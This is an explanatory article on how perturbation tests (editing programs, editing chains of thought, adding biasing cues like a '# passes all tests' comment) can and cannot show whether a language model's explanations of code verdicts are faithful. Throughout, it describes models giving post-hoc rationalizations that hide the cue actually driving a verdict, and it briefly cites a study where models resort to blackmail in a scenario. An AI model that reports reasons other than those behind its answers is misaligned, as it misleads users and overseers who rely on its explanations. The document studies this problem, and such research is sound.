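# What verdict changes under perturbation can and cannot show about the faithfulness of code explanations

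## Verdicts, explanations and the four kinds of perturbation test

Programmers ask large language models to judge code as well as to write it. They may ask whether a function is correct, whether it has a security hole, or what it returns for a given input. The model's short answer ("incorrect", "vulnerable", "returns 6") is its verdict. The model usually adds an explanation that gives grounds for the verdict, and readers rely on it when they decide whether to believe the verdict and what to repair. But a model can write a good explanation that has little to do with how it reached the verdict. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has made this point about the reasoning text that models write before they answer, saying that nothing in particular forces that text to match the process behind the answer.

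A perturbation test is a common way to check. The tester makes a deliberate edit to the program, the explanation or the prompt, runs the model again, and looks at whether the verdict changes. Four versions of the test recur in the literature, and one small Python function is enough to illustrate all of them. It should return the largest element of a non-empty list of numbers:

```python
def largest(xs):
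    best = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

The fault is in the line `best = 0`. No negative number is larger than 0, so for the list `[-3, -1]` the loop never updates `best`, and the function returns 0, which is not in the list. The function returns the right result for any list that contains a zero or a positive number. Suppose a model answers "incorrect" and explains that `best` starts at 0, so the function fails when every number is negative. That explanation is true of the code, but the model may have answered "incorrect" for a different reason.

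A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer and can read while answering, so it can influence the verdict. An explanation written after the verdict can't influence it, though it may still correctly describe what led to it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, apply one definition of faithfulness to both kinds of explanation but use different tests for each.

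### Faithful, plausible, sound and post-hoc

That definition goes back to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper about explaining language-processing models. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. It is plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg complained that researchers kept confusing the two. They ruled out human judgment of an explanation's quality as evidence of faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. They also wanted to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out.

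The text of a chain of thought can reveal little about how much each step affects the answer, as an example from competition geometry shows. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) compared two steps in one chain of thought. In both, the model wonders whether it set up the problem incorrectly, and the two steps look equally important on the page. The researchers restarted the model repeatedly from points before and after each step. The first step did not change the chance of reaching the model's final answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

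A tester can also check whether an explanation of code is sound without knowing anything about the model. An explanation is sound if its statements about the program are true and support the verdict, whether or not the model relied on them. For example, running `largest([-3, -1])` is enough to confirm the explanation above. An explanation can be sound or faithful without being both. The model answers "incorrect" throughout the table, and is right each time.

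| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound** | The model worked through `[-3, -1]`, got 0, and answered "incorrect" on that ground. It cites `best = 0`. | The model answered "incorrect" because the prompt attributes the code to a beginner. It cites `best = 0`. |
| **Unsound** | The model misread the loop as skipping the last element and answered "incorrect" on that ground. It cites the skipped element. | The model answered "incorrect" because the prompt attributes the code to a beginner. It cites a skipped last element. |

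People tend to overlook the lower left cell. The explanation there is false, because the loop does not skip anything, but it is faithful, because it describes a mistake the model relied on. In the upper right cell, a programmer could use the explanation to fix the function without noticing anything wrong with the explanation, but someone using it to predict how the model will judge the next beginner's code would be badly misled.

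That upper right case is a post-hoc rationalization, an explanation written to justify a verdict that was reached in another way. The word "post-hoc" alone is used more loosely. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) use it for any reasoning produced after the conclusion was settled, even if the reasoning comes first on the page. They add that post-hoc reasoning may still be faithful, and that other reasoning may be unfaithful. For example, a model might spot `best = 0` on its first pass over the code, settle on "incorrect", and then write three sentences that accurately describe that fault but have no effect on the verdict. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) define post-hoc reasoning more narrowly, as steps constructed to rationalize a predetermined answer *instead of* reflecting the actual decision process, which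 makes it unfaithful by definition.

Shen's group counted how often being right and being faithful diverge, though not for code. Two annotators labelled chains of thought from four models on questions in logic, mathematics, biology and general fact. Of 790 chains that ended in a right answer, they judged 185 unfaithful; of 393 that ended in a wrong answer, they judged 189 faithful. These figures sort cases by whether the final answer was right, not by whether the explanation was sound. The annotators also judged faithfulness by looking for signs in the text, such as skipped steps, which Jacovi and Goldberg would treat as evidence of plausibility. So the counts are a reason to distinguish the properties, but not a good estimate of how often they diverge. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) reports a related split in code,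 where experts found flaws in some of the reasoning behind correct predictions of a program's output.

### Editing the program

A meaning-preserving edit changes the program's text but not its behaviour. In the running example, the tester might rename `best` to `v1` or replace `if x > best` with `if best < x`. The function still returns the same results, including the wrong ones. The reason the model gave still holds, so a model that used its explanation should answer "incorrect" again and point to the same line, even if its text has changed.

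Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeCrash*, built a large set of such edits for the task of predicting a program's output. They replaced meaningful names with placeholders, used 16 templates to rewrite conditions as longer equivalents, and inserted code that never runs. They ran every edited program to check that it still worked. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, asked for a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" on contest solutions in five programming languages. One of their edits replaced each variable name with a string of 24 random letters, and another added an unused function at the top of the file.

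A meaning-changing edit alters what the program does. For example, replacing `best = 0` with `best = xs[0]` repairs the function. This removes the only reason given in the explanation, so a model that relied on it should switch to "correct". The tester can also start from the repaired function and change `>` to `<`, so that it returns the smallest element. The model should then answer "incorrect" and name the comparison in its explanation.

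Jacovi and Goldberg describe erasure tests, a forerunner of both kinds of program edit. These tests check explanations that rank parts of an input by importance. The tester deletes the highest-ranked parts and expects the prediction to change, or deletes the lowest-ranked parts and expects it to stay the same.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a test more similar to inserting a fault, in which Atanasova and colleagues (2023) put random adjectives in front of nouns in ordinary sentences. If an inserted word changes the model's prediction but does not appear in the new explanation, the explanation counts as unfaithful. If the prediction stays the same, the test gives no information about faithfulness. Applied to code, the rule would be that if inserting a fault flips the verdict, the explanation that follows should mention the fault.

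### Editing the explanation

Here the tester leaves the program unchanged and rewrites the model's reasoning. For example, the tester changes the sentence about `best` starting at 0 to "`best` starts at the first element, so lists of negative numbers work too", presents the altered text as the model's own, and asks for the verdict. A model that draws its verdict from the explanation should now answer "correct", even though the program still contains the faulty line. The test suits a chain of thought, which comes before the verdict. An explanation written after the verdict can only affect a new verdict if the tester puts it into a new prompt, and the model is then answering a somewhat different question.

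In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested four ways of altering a chain of thought, and later work followed their approach. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions, none about code.

- In the truncation test they cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn and asked for the answer straight away. If the answer depends on the later steps, the early cuts should often change it.
- For the inserted-mistake test, a second language model rewrote one sentence so that it contained an error, and the original model continued from there. A model that reads its own reasoning should often end up somewhere else.
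- The paraphrase test reworded the opening of the reasoning, kept its content, and let the model continue. If the content does the work, accuracy should hold. A drop would suggest that the exact wording carried hidden information.
- The filler test replaced the whole chain with dots. If the model merely benefits from having more text to compute over, the dots should help as much as the reasoning did.

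How often the chain of thought changed the model's answer depended heavily on the subject. It did so less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. Paraphrasing barely changed accuracy, and dots did not improve it.

Later researchers turned these tests into pass-or-fail rules for single explanations. In the version that Zaman and Srivastava restate in *A Causal Lens*, an explanation counts as unfaithful if truncation, a mistake or filler leaves the answer unchanged, or if paraphrasing changes it. Researchers still use these kinds of edits. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), for example, rewords the mathematical reasoning of newer models and inserts plausible but wrong next steps.

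An explanation of code can be precise enough that an edit to it has exactly one right consequence. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) gave models short Python functions with an input and had them write out the value of each variable step by step (an execution trace) before predicting the output. The researchers then changed one value in the trace and worked out which output the altered trace implied. For `largest([3, 7, 5])`, a correct trace takes `best` through 0, 3, 7 and 7, and the output is 7. If the tester changes the value after the second element from 7 to 9, the altered trace ends in 9, because the last element, 5, is not larger than 9. A model that follows the trace should answer 9, while a model that goes back to the program will answer 7.

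Their stricter score, written *F*<sub>Strong</sub>, counts a case only if the model's first answer agrees with its own trace and its answer after the edit agrees with the edited trace. The researchers also tested the reverse edit, replacing a wrong trace with a right one to see whether the answer improved.

### Adding a cue

The last design leaves the program and explanation unchanged and adds a cue that favours a particular verdict. In the running example, the tester adds the comment `# passes all tests` above the function. Python ignores comments, so this edit also preserves the program's meaning, but unlike renaming a variable, it gives a reader a reason to call the function correct. If the model's verdict rests on `best = 0`, it should stay "incorrect". If it changes to "correct", the new explanation should include the comment among its reasons, and the tester checks whether it does.

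Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 with biased prompts. In the setting that Lanham and colleagues summarise, worked examples in the prompt biased the model toward a certain answer. The model gave that answer but stated some other reason for it in its chain of thought. Anthropic later ran the same kind of test on reasoning models.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe the procedure for multiple-choice questions. The tester records the model's answer without a hint, then picks one of the other options at random and adds a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". The test counts only cases where the model switches to the hinted option. A second language model then checks whether the chain of thought in those cases mentions the hint. The chain of thought is scored as faithful if it does and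 unfaithful if it doesn't, although this result, like every other in these tests, can be interpreted in more than one way.

Researchers have run closely similar tests on code. Moon and colleagues removed all comments from their contest solutions and then added the words "correct code" at the top. Other versions had a comment implying an expert author, a comment from a self-declared beginner, or a false description of the task. Lam and colleagues added misleading comments, wrong hints and misleading `print` statements. A tool that strips comments would leave the `print` statements in place.

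Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested security verdicts in *Words Speak Louder Than Code* by keeping the code identical and varying the prompt around it. The prompt attributed the code to a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer, framed the task in a reassuring or alarming way, or reported that an earlier analysis had found the code safe or vulnerable. Such cues also arise in practice, since review tools like CodeRabbit routinely pass commit messages and descriptions to the model along with the code.

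The last two code-judging studies, Moon's and Shahriar's, mainly measure how often the verdict is right and how far it moves when the cue changes. Testing faithfulness with the same material also requires checking whether the explanation mentions the cue. But Shahriar's group limited each explanation to ten words to keep the models comparable, which leaves little room to name both a fault in the code and the author's job title.

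## What follows from a verdict that changes or stays the same

All four designs produce the same kind of result: the new verdict differs from the old one or it doesn't. To get from there to a conclusion about the explanation, the tester needs a causal model, which is an account of what can influence what. Here it has three parts: the program *x* (not the loop variable in `largest`), the explanation *e* and the verdict *v*. With a chain of thought, the program influences the explanation, and the explanation can influence the verdict. But the program is still in the prompt when the model answers, so it can also influence the verdict directly:

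```
x → e → v     through the explanation
x → v         directly
```

A model that answers "incorrect" for the faulty `largest` may have reached that verdict through its sentence about `best = 0`, directly from the code without using the sentence, or partly in each way.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let *V*(*x*, *e*) be the probability that the model answers "incorrect" when given program *x* and explanation *e*, and let *E*(*x*) be the explanation it writes when given only *x*. A probability is more useful than a verdict. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) points out that a yes-or-no test registers an edit that moves an answer from 49% to 51% but misses one that moves it from 1% to 49%.

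Now suppose the tester replaces *x* with an edited program *x*′. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defined four quantities that carry over to this case:

- The total effect is *V*(*x*′, *E*(*x*′)) − *V*(*x*, *E*(*x*)). The tester changes the program and lets the model write a new explanation.
- The controlled direct effect is *V*(*x*′, *e*) − *V*(*x*, *e*). The tester changes the program but holds the explanation at some chosen text *e*.
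- The natural direct effect is *V*(*x*′, *E*(*x*)) − *V*(*x*, *E*(*x*)). The tester changes the program but gives the model the explanation that it wrote for the original.
- The natural indirect effect is *V*(*x*, *E*(*x*′)) − *V*(*x*, *E*(*x*)). The tester keeps the original program but gives the model the explanation that it would have written for the edited one.

If the model writes a different explanation each time, these effects become averages over many runs. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), a survey of causal inference, associates controlled effects with direct manipulation and natural effects with underlying mechanisms. Faithfulness concerns mechanism, so natural effects are more relevant. Pearl's examples included drug trials, where natural effects are hard to measure because researchers can rarely observe the same patient both with and without treatment. A tester can avoid this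 problem with a language model by putting any explanation under any program and running the model again.

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear systems, but not always in others. Pearl proved that, in general, the total effect equals the natural direct effect *minus* the natural indirect effect of the reverse change, from *x*′ back to *x*. Suppose a model answers "incorrect" if it detects a fault in the program or if its explanation reports one. Repairing `best = 0` and letting the model write a new explanation moves *V* from 1 to 0, so the total effect is −1. But the repaired program with the old explanation still gets "incorrect", and so does the faulty program with the new explanation, so both natural effects are 0. The reverse indirect effect, which comes from replacing the new explanation with the old one under the repaired program, is 1, and 0 − 1 gives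 the total of −1. A tester who looked only at the two natural effects would conclude that neither route affected the verdict, although either one was enough to produce it.

### What a program edit measures

When a tester edits the program and reruns the model, the model writes a new explanation as well as a new verdict. Comparing the verdicts gives the total effect of the edit, but doesn't show how much of that effect passed through the explanation. For example, two extreme models could both switch to "correct" when the tester repairs `best = 0`, giving each a total effect of −1. One takes its verdict entirely from its explanation, so its natural direct effect is 0 and its natural indirect effect is −1. The other ignores its explanation, so its natural direct effect is −1 and its natural indirect effect is 0.

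A total effect of zero is no easier to interpret, because effects along two routes can cancel out. Pearl's example, which he took from Hesslow, is a contraceptive pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill may raise the risk directly, but it also prevents pregnancies, which raise the risk too. Similarly, the comment `# passes all tests` could push a model toward "correct" while also prompting it to write a longer check that exposes the fault.

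Zaman and Srivastava separated the two routes for hints in multiple-choice questions. They used chains of thought that never mentioned the hint and measured how much each route raised the probability of the hinted answer. With a hint from a "Stanford professor", the three smaller models they tested all showed a clear indirect effect on all three question sets. But the direct effect was significantly larger for Gemma 3 4B on two of the sets, while the indirect effect was larger for Llama 3 8B on two. So different models can switch to the hinted answer by different routes, and we can't tell which from the switch alone.

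### What an explanation edit measures

Editing the explanation while keeping the program fixed seems to test faithfulness more directly. The tester measures *V*(*x*, *e*″) − *V*(*x*, *e*), where *e*″ is text that the tester supplied. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar test under the name "controlled indirect effect", although it covers only the last link, from explanation to verdict. The test measures how the model responds to *e*″, which can differ from how the model's own text affected the original verdict. A model may defer to the supplied text even though its own had no effect on the original verdict, or reject the supplied text even though it relied on its own.

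Somov and colleagues' execution-trace experiments provide the most direct evidence for code. The largest model they tested, a Qwen 3 model with 235 billion parameters, gave an output that matched its own trace in 74% of cases, but after the researchers edited the trace, its output matched the new version in only 17%. For the smaller Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 60% and 47%. Telling an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to treat the trace as the ultimate truth did not change its strict score. But when the models had to pass the trace to a tool that worked out the output, the gap largely closed, and the Qwen models improved most. The researchers concluded that capable models had been bypassing the trace and computing the answer from the source code.

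That seems right for traces that contradict the program. It is much weaker evidence about the unedited run, where a correct trace and the program imply the same output. A model could have used its own trace and gone back to the source only when the two disagreed.

The origin of the new text also matters. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found this in *Thought Branches*, in a setting far from code. They gave reasoning models a scenario in which models often resort to blackmail, then inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other options into the chain of thought. The sentences had almost no effect when they were handwritten or taken from other models or from the same model's other runs. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail entirely. A tester who had tried only handwritten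 sentences might have concluded that the reasoning hardly mattered.

### Explanations written after the verdict

So far the explanation has come first. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) sets out the difference in order: with a chain of thought, the model generates *e* from *x* and then *v* from both, while with a later explanation it generates *v* from *x* and then *e* from both. In the second arrangement the arrow runs from verdict to explanation:

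```
x → v → e     and     x → e
```

Editing *e* can't change a verdict the model has already given. The effect is zero for every model and every edit, whether the explanation is an accurate report or an invention, so the result carries no information about faithfulness.

This is why Siegel and colleagues distinguished two properties in their 2024 paper. Explanatory faithfulness is the property Jacovi and Goldberg defined, and it is what "faithful" means here. Causal faithfulness also requires that the decision depend on the text. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* that only reasoning that comes before the answer can therefore be causally faithful, though a later explanation can still be accurate.

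Wang and colleagues set a much stricter standard. They call a chain of thought faithful only if the input affects the answer through the reasoning alone, so that the answer's probability given both the input *x* and the reasoning *e* is the same as its probability given *e*. By that definition, a model is unfaithful if it spots `best = 0` directly, settles on "incorrect" and then describes exactly what it spotted. The definition suits their purpose, which is to train models to answer from their reasoning without direct access to the question, but it's a poor test of whether an explanation is true of the model that wrote it. A careful model that checks its own reasoning against the program before answering would also count as unfaithful.

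### Eight results and their readings

The table covers the four designs and both outcomes for a case where the original verdict was "incorrect" and the explanation cited `best = 0`. In the edited explanation, `best` starts at the first element.

| Edit | Verdict | Quick reading | Another way to get the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning-preserving program edit | Changes | The verdict rested on names or layout, so the explanation was unfaithful. | The model used the stated reason at first, then misread the less familiar rewrite. |
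| Meaning-preserving program edit | Stays | The verdict rests on the program's behaviour, as the explanation states. | The verdict rests on something the edit left in place, such as a prompt that attributes the code to a beginner. |
| Repair of the cited fault | Changes | The model relied on the cited fault. | The model treats any `= 0` at the start of a function as suspicious and never worked out what it does here. |
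| Repair of the cited fault | Stays | The cited fault was not the reason. | The program has another fault and is still incorrect. |
| Explanation edit | Changes | The model draws its verdict from its explanation. | The model deferred to the planted text, although its own text had played no part. |
| Explanation edit | Stays | The explanation was a post-hoc rationalization. | The model noticed the planted error and went back to the program. |
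| Added cue | Changes, and the explanation omits the cue | The explanation hides the real reason. | The cue altered the reasoning, and the reasoning led to the verdict. The explanation is incomplete. |
| Added cue | Stays | The cue had no influence, so the explanation is trustworthy. | The cue moved the probability without tipping the verdict. |

In every row where the verdict changes, it might also have changed if the tester had run the same input again. A tester who relies on the quick readings will reject some faithful explanations and accept some unfaithful ones.

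In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) had a GPT-4o agent answer questions about general knowledge, science and mathematics, contradicted the first step of its reasoning, and let it continue. In one case he planted a denial that humans cause global warming, and the final answer was almost identical to the original. He counted such unchanged answers as violations, found them in about 77% of the 30 chains he audited, and concluded that this proved the reasoning was theatre that did not produce the answer. But he also reports that the agent often identified the contradiction in a later step and returned to its earlier view. An agent that does this may well be using its reasoning, since the correction happens there. The experiment does establish that a planted falsehood rarely changed the answers to factual questions. In mathematics, where the agent had more to work out, the violation rate was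 only 20%.

*RFEval* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning faithfulness, includes in its scoring the opposite inference, from a changed answer to an explanation that influences the answer. The test inserts an argument for a different position. The reasoning counts as having causal influence if either its stance or the answer changes, and as faithful if the outputs before and after the insertion are also each internally consistent. The consistency requirement rules out cases such as reasoning that argues for one answer and ends with another, but not a model that goes along with any argument in its context, because such a model can be consistent both times.

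Zaman and Srivastava argue that researchers have confused unfaithfulness with incompleteness, since a short explanation may simply leave out the cue. If so, repeated attempts should sometimes produce an explanation that mentions it. They sampled many chains of thought per question and kept those that ended in the hinted answer. With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts, though the other two small models stayed below 50%. When the hint was in metadata or a pattern of black squares, extra attempts barely helped these models. Incompleteness is therefore a plausible reason for omitting some cues, but a weak one for others. The 90% figure is also unreliable, because the language model used to detect mentions had a precision of only 36%, and each of the 16 attempts could produce a false positive.

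An explanation that mentions the cue isn't necessarily more faithful. Siegel's group noted in 2024 that a model could pass the mention test every time by repeating its whole input as the explanation. On one set of common-sense questions, the models' explanations often mentioned the inserted words, but hardly more often when those words had influenced the answer than when they hadn't.

### Two faults and one repair

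The row about repairing the cited fault deserves a worked example, because the quick reading looks so reasonable there. The model gave a reason, the tester removed it, and the verdict didn't move. Here is `largest` with a second fault:

```python
def largest(xs):
    best = 0
    for x in xs[:-1]:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

The expression `xs[:-1]` means "all of `xs` except the last element", so the loop now skips the last number. For `[2, 5]` the function returns 2.

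Suppose a model checks the code from the top and reports the first fault it finds. It reaches `best = 0`, finds that lists of negative numbers will fail, answers "incorrect" and cites that line. The explanation is correct, and it is faithful because it describes exactly what the model did. The tester then replaces `best = 0` with `best = xs[0]` and runs the model again. The model now gets past that line, reaches `xs[:-1]` and answers "incorrect" because the loop skips the last element. This answer is also correct, since the function still returns 2 for `[2, 5]`. A tester who looked only at the unchanged verdict would wrongly call the original explanation unfaithful.

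This is overdetermination. Each fault is sufficient for the verdict, so repairing only the loop would not have changed it either. The tester wrongly assumes that if the model relied on a fault, removing that fault must change the verdict. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) examines the same problem in research on the internals of neural networks and concludes that it makes tests of this kind systematically miss real causes. Testing more programs won't correct the error, because every program with a second fault biases the result in the same direction.

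Steps in a chain of thought can be redundant in the same way. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports how often removing a step changes a model's answer, and acknowledges that a model with several redundant lines of reasoning would look "decorative" on this test even if it used them all. The rate was 37% for a MiniMax model, which the paper treats as compatible with about three redundant lines, and 91% for DeepSeek-R1 on the GSM8K mathematics problems, which suggests a single line. The paper also calls passing the test a necessary condition for faithfulness, which contradicts its own account of redundancy, because a faithful model with three lines of reasoning can fail.

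Two other models would give the same two verdicts in the two-fault example. One noticed both faults but mentioned only one, so its explanation is true but incomplete. The other answered "incorrect" because the prompt attributed the code to a beginner, and cited `best = 0` as a pretext.

### Mechanisms that respond alike

*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) states this kind of problem as a theorem. The paper defines a behavioural detector as any method that scores faithfulness purely from a model's responses to a set of interventions. Let *I* be the set of interventions, for example "repair the first line" and "rename the variables". For a model *M*, let *R<sub>I</sub>*(*M*) be the list of all interventions in *I*, each paired with the model's response. The detector's score is some function *g* of that list, *D*(*M*) = *g*(*R<sub>I</sub>*(*M*)).

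Suppose the stated reasoning produces the answer in mechanism *M*<sub>f</sub> but is epiphenomenal in mechanism *M*<sub>u</sub>, meaning that the model writes it but it has no effect on the answer. The theorem is that if *R<sub>I</sub>*(*M*<sub>f</sub>) = *R<sub>I</sub>*(*M*<sub>u</sub>), then *D*(*M*<sub>f</sub>) = *D*(*M*<sub>u</sub>). To prove this, let *p* be the shared list of responses. Then *D*(*M*<sub>f</sub>) = *g*(*p*) = *D*(*M*<sub>u</sub>), because a function returns only one value for each input. Using a cut-off to turn the score into a yes-or-no judgment can't distinguish the mechanisms either, since equal scores fall on the same side of it.

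The argument is nearly trivial, but it shows that a better scoring formula, a larger detector, or more data from the same interventions won't separate the two mechanisms. The theorem doesn't establish how often two such mechanisms respond alike. It also applies only to a fixed set of interventions, and Mohammad and colleagues note that a richer set, or access to the model's internal states, may separate them.

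In the two-fault example one more edit is enough:

| Program | Model that looks for faults and cites the first | Model that answers "incorrect" to any code by a beginner |
|---|---|---|
| Both faults present | incorrect | incorrect |
| Only `best = 0` repaired | incorrect | incorrect |
| Only the loop repaired | incorrect | incorrect |
| Both repaired | correct | incorrect |

No score based on the verdicts for only the first three programs can distinguish these models, but the fourth program does. Recording the explanations along with the verdicts can also help. After the first repair, the model that looks for faults will switch from citing `best = 0` to citing the loop, while a model that writes pretexts may or may not.

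But a richer set can still fail to distinguish other pairs of models. A model that finds faults directly from the code, without using the explanation it writes, would match the fault-seeking model on all four programs. Editing the explanation might separate the two, as long as the model that uses its explanation accepts the edited version. If that model checks the explanation against the program and rejects the planted error, the two models' responses will still match.

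*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a tiny network with the same structure. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Accounts of the network that include only A, only B, or both all predict every output correctly. Preferring the smallest account doesn't identify a single one, because the accounts with only A and only B are equally small. Setting one node at a time by hand rules out both of these accounts. With the input at 0, switching A to 1 changes the output to 1, which the account without A fails to predict, and switching B to 1 does the same for the account without B. In larger networks, redundant routes may operate in some contexts and not in others, and finding a set of interventions that separates them is still an open problem.

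## Why a verdict can survive damage to an explanation the model was using

A model can rely on its sentence about `best = 0` and still answer "incorrect" after a tester makes that sentence false, so the unchanged verdict does not show that the sentence never mattered. This can happen in at least four ways. The model may work out the verdict again from the program, or detect the error in the edited sentence and correct it. It may have a second ground for the verdict, as in the function with two faults. Or the edit may lower the probability of "incorrect" but leave it above that of "correct".

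Researchers have studied these possibilities mostly in arithmetic, logic and question answering, so the rates below may not hold for code.

### Going back to the program

The program stays in the prompt, so the model can always judge it again without using its explanation. In `largest`, the faulty line is obvious, and a capable model doesn't need the explanation to find it. But if finding the fault requires tracking six variables through a nested loop, the model may have to rely on what it wrote, and a false value there is more likely to affect the verdict.

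Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured the effect of difficulty using mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, had answered correctly in at least three steps. They altered one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. Another language model then sorted most of the 21,238 continuations into three kinds. In silent bypass, the model continues as if the step hadn't been altered and reaches the right answer. In self-correction, it points out the error and recovers. In error propagation, it follows the altered step to a wrong answer.

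| Question set | Accuracy before editing | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The split between bypass and self-correction is unreliable. Jia and Mu used four versions of the judge's instructions to reclassify 15,336 continuations that had not propagated the error, and the share of bypasses ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Error propagation is a more reliable category because it requires a wrong final answer. Even so, two human annotators put its rate at 24% in a random sample from BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 44% from the automatic labels. The lower figure was still above the rates on MMLU (15%) and GSM8K (0%).

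The table also mixes differences between datasets with differences between edits, because the researchers altered numbers in GSM8K and inserted bad arguments in the other two sets. To separate the two effects, they tried both kinds of edit on GSM8K and on a set of hard arithmetic problems. Altered numbers led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and 64.5% on the hard problems. For bad arguments, the figures were 6.5% and 18.6%. So even with the same kind of edit, the same model's answers can seem to depend on its reasoning for hard problems but not for easy ones. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar rise. A small DeepSeek model trained for reasoning rarely propagated errors on any set, and did so less on MMLU (2.7%) than on GSM8K (5.1%), although its accuracy was higher on MMLU.

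Jia and Mu say that a high bypass rate is compatible with faithful reasoning, because their test measures only how tightly the written text constrains what comes next.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied what models write when they can't do a task without writing out their reasoning. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), researchers gave models a clue to the answer for mathematics problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts. A model that then got the problem right had almost certainly used the clue. Some clues stated the answer outright. Others had to be worked out, such as a note in a code repository that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The researchers counted a clue as requiring a chain of thought if the model could work it out without one at most 1% of the time.

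In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. The standard was lenient, since a model passed if it wrote down every major step in solving the clue, even if it wrote that it had seen the calculation in a dream. When the researchers required the model to acknowledge the clue, models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. The researchers had also used a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues. The result is good evidence that models write down work they can't do silently, but it doesn't show that they accurately report where the work came from.

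Ward, Gould and Woodruff report in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the length of task models can complete without a chain of thought has doubled roughly every year. A newer model may therefore judge without written reasoning a program that an older model had to work through in writing. If the newer model's verdicts survive more edits to its explanations, that alone doesn't mean the explanations are less faithful.

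### Noticing the edit

In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) studied what GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, does with an altered step when adding two three-digit numbers. They chose a very simple task that the model might be able to do with or without written steps. The model's own chains of thought varied in format, so the researchers generated 256 in a standard form. For 111 + 435, the chain splits 435 into 400, 30 and 5, adds them one at a time to get 511, 541 and 546, and then states the sum twice before the final answer.

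Kang's group changed a number in the chain and checked the next number the model produced. For example, if "511 + 30" becomes "611 + 30", a model that uses the written number should continue with 641. Averaged over five steps, the model produced the matching altered number 39.3% of the time. At the step where it only had to copy the finished sum, it copied the altered sum about half the time and otherwise gave the original. The group concluded that, at least half the time, the model had already determined its answer independently of the chain. The result doesn't establish this, because the model could also have recomputed the sum when the altered number didn't fit.

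In a second experiment, the model continued freely to the end after each edit. Two annotators labelled 60 of the continuations by hand, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled all 3,072.

| What the model did after the edit | By hand (60) | Automatic (3,072) |
|---|---|---|
| Openly corrected the error | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Followed the error to a wrong answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Added a compensating step and reached the right answer | 10.0% | 15.7% |
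| Followed the error, then stated the right answer anyway | 13.3% | 6.0% |

The 60 continuations came from only five addition problems, with 12 edits to each, but the automatic labels also show open correction in about two thirds of cases. So the final answer usually survived because the model wrote out a correction of the error. Kang and colleagues count both open correction, which leads to the right answer, and following the error, which leads to a wrong one, as signs that a model uses its reasoning. They therefore reject measuring unfaithfulness by how often the original answer survives an inserted mistake, a practice they trace to Lanham's group.

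They also caution that an open correction may be a rationalization. The model may already have the final sum and write "Wait" because the altered step won't lead to it. A model that was checking its addition could write the same words. The last two rows of the table are easier to interpret, because there the model visibly steers the text toward an answer that the text doesn't support. But all four rows describe what the model did after an edit, and it may have treated the unedited chain differently.

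Models can also recover without writing any correction. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic mistakes in the reasoning of four models. On GSM8K problems, three DeepSeek-R1 models carried the mistake through to a wrong conclusion in their reasoning but then gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They corrected the mistake openly in under 6%. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, recovered openly in 42.7% of cases on GSM8K and 81.9% on a harder set.

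The researchers checked whether the DeepSeek and Qwen models had memorized the answers or solved the problems again from the question. The silent recoveries persisted on newly written problems and when the researchers hid the question before the final answer. Hiding the question may not have prevented the models from solving the problem again, since the reasoning may have contained enough of it. The researchers also found a direction in the models' internal values that affected recovery. Adding it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy after planted mistakes from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to slightly above 50%.

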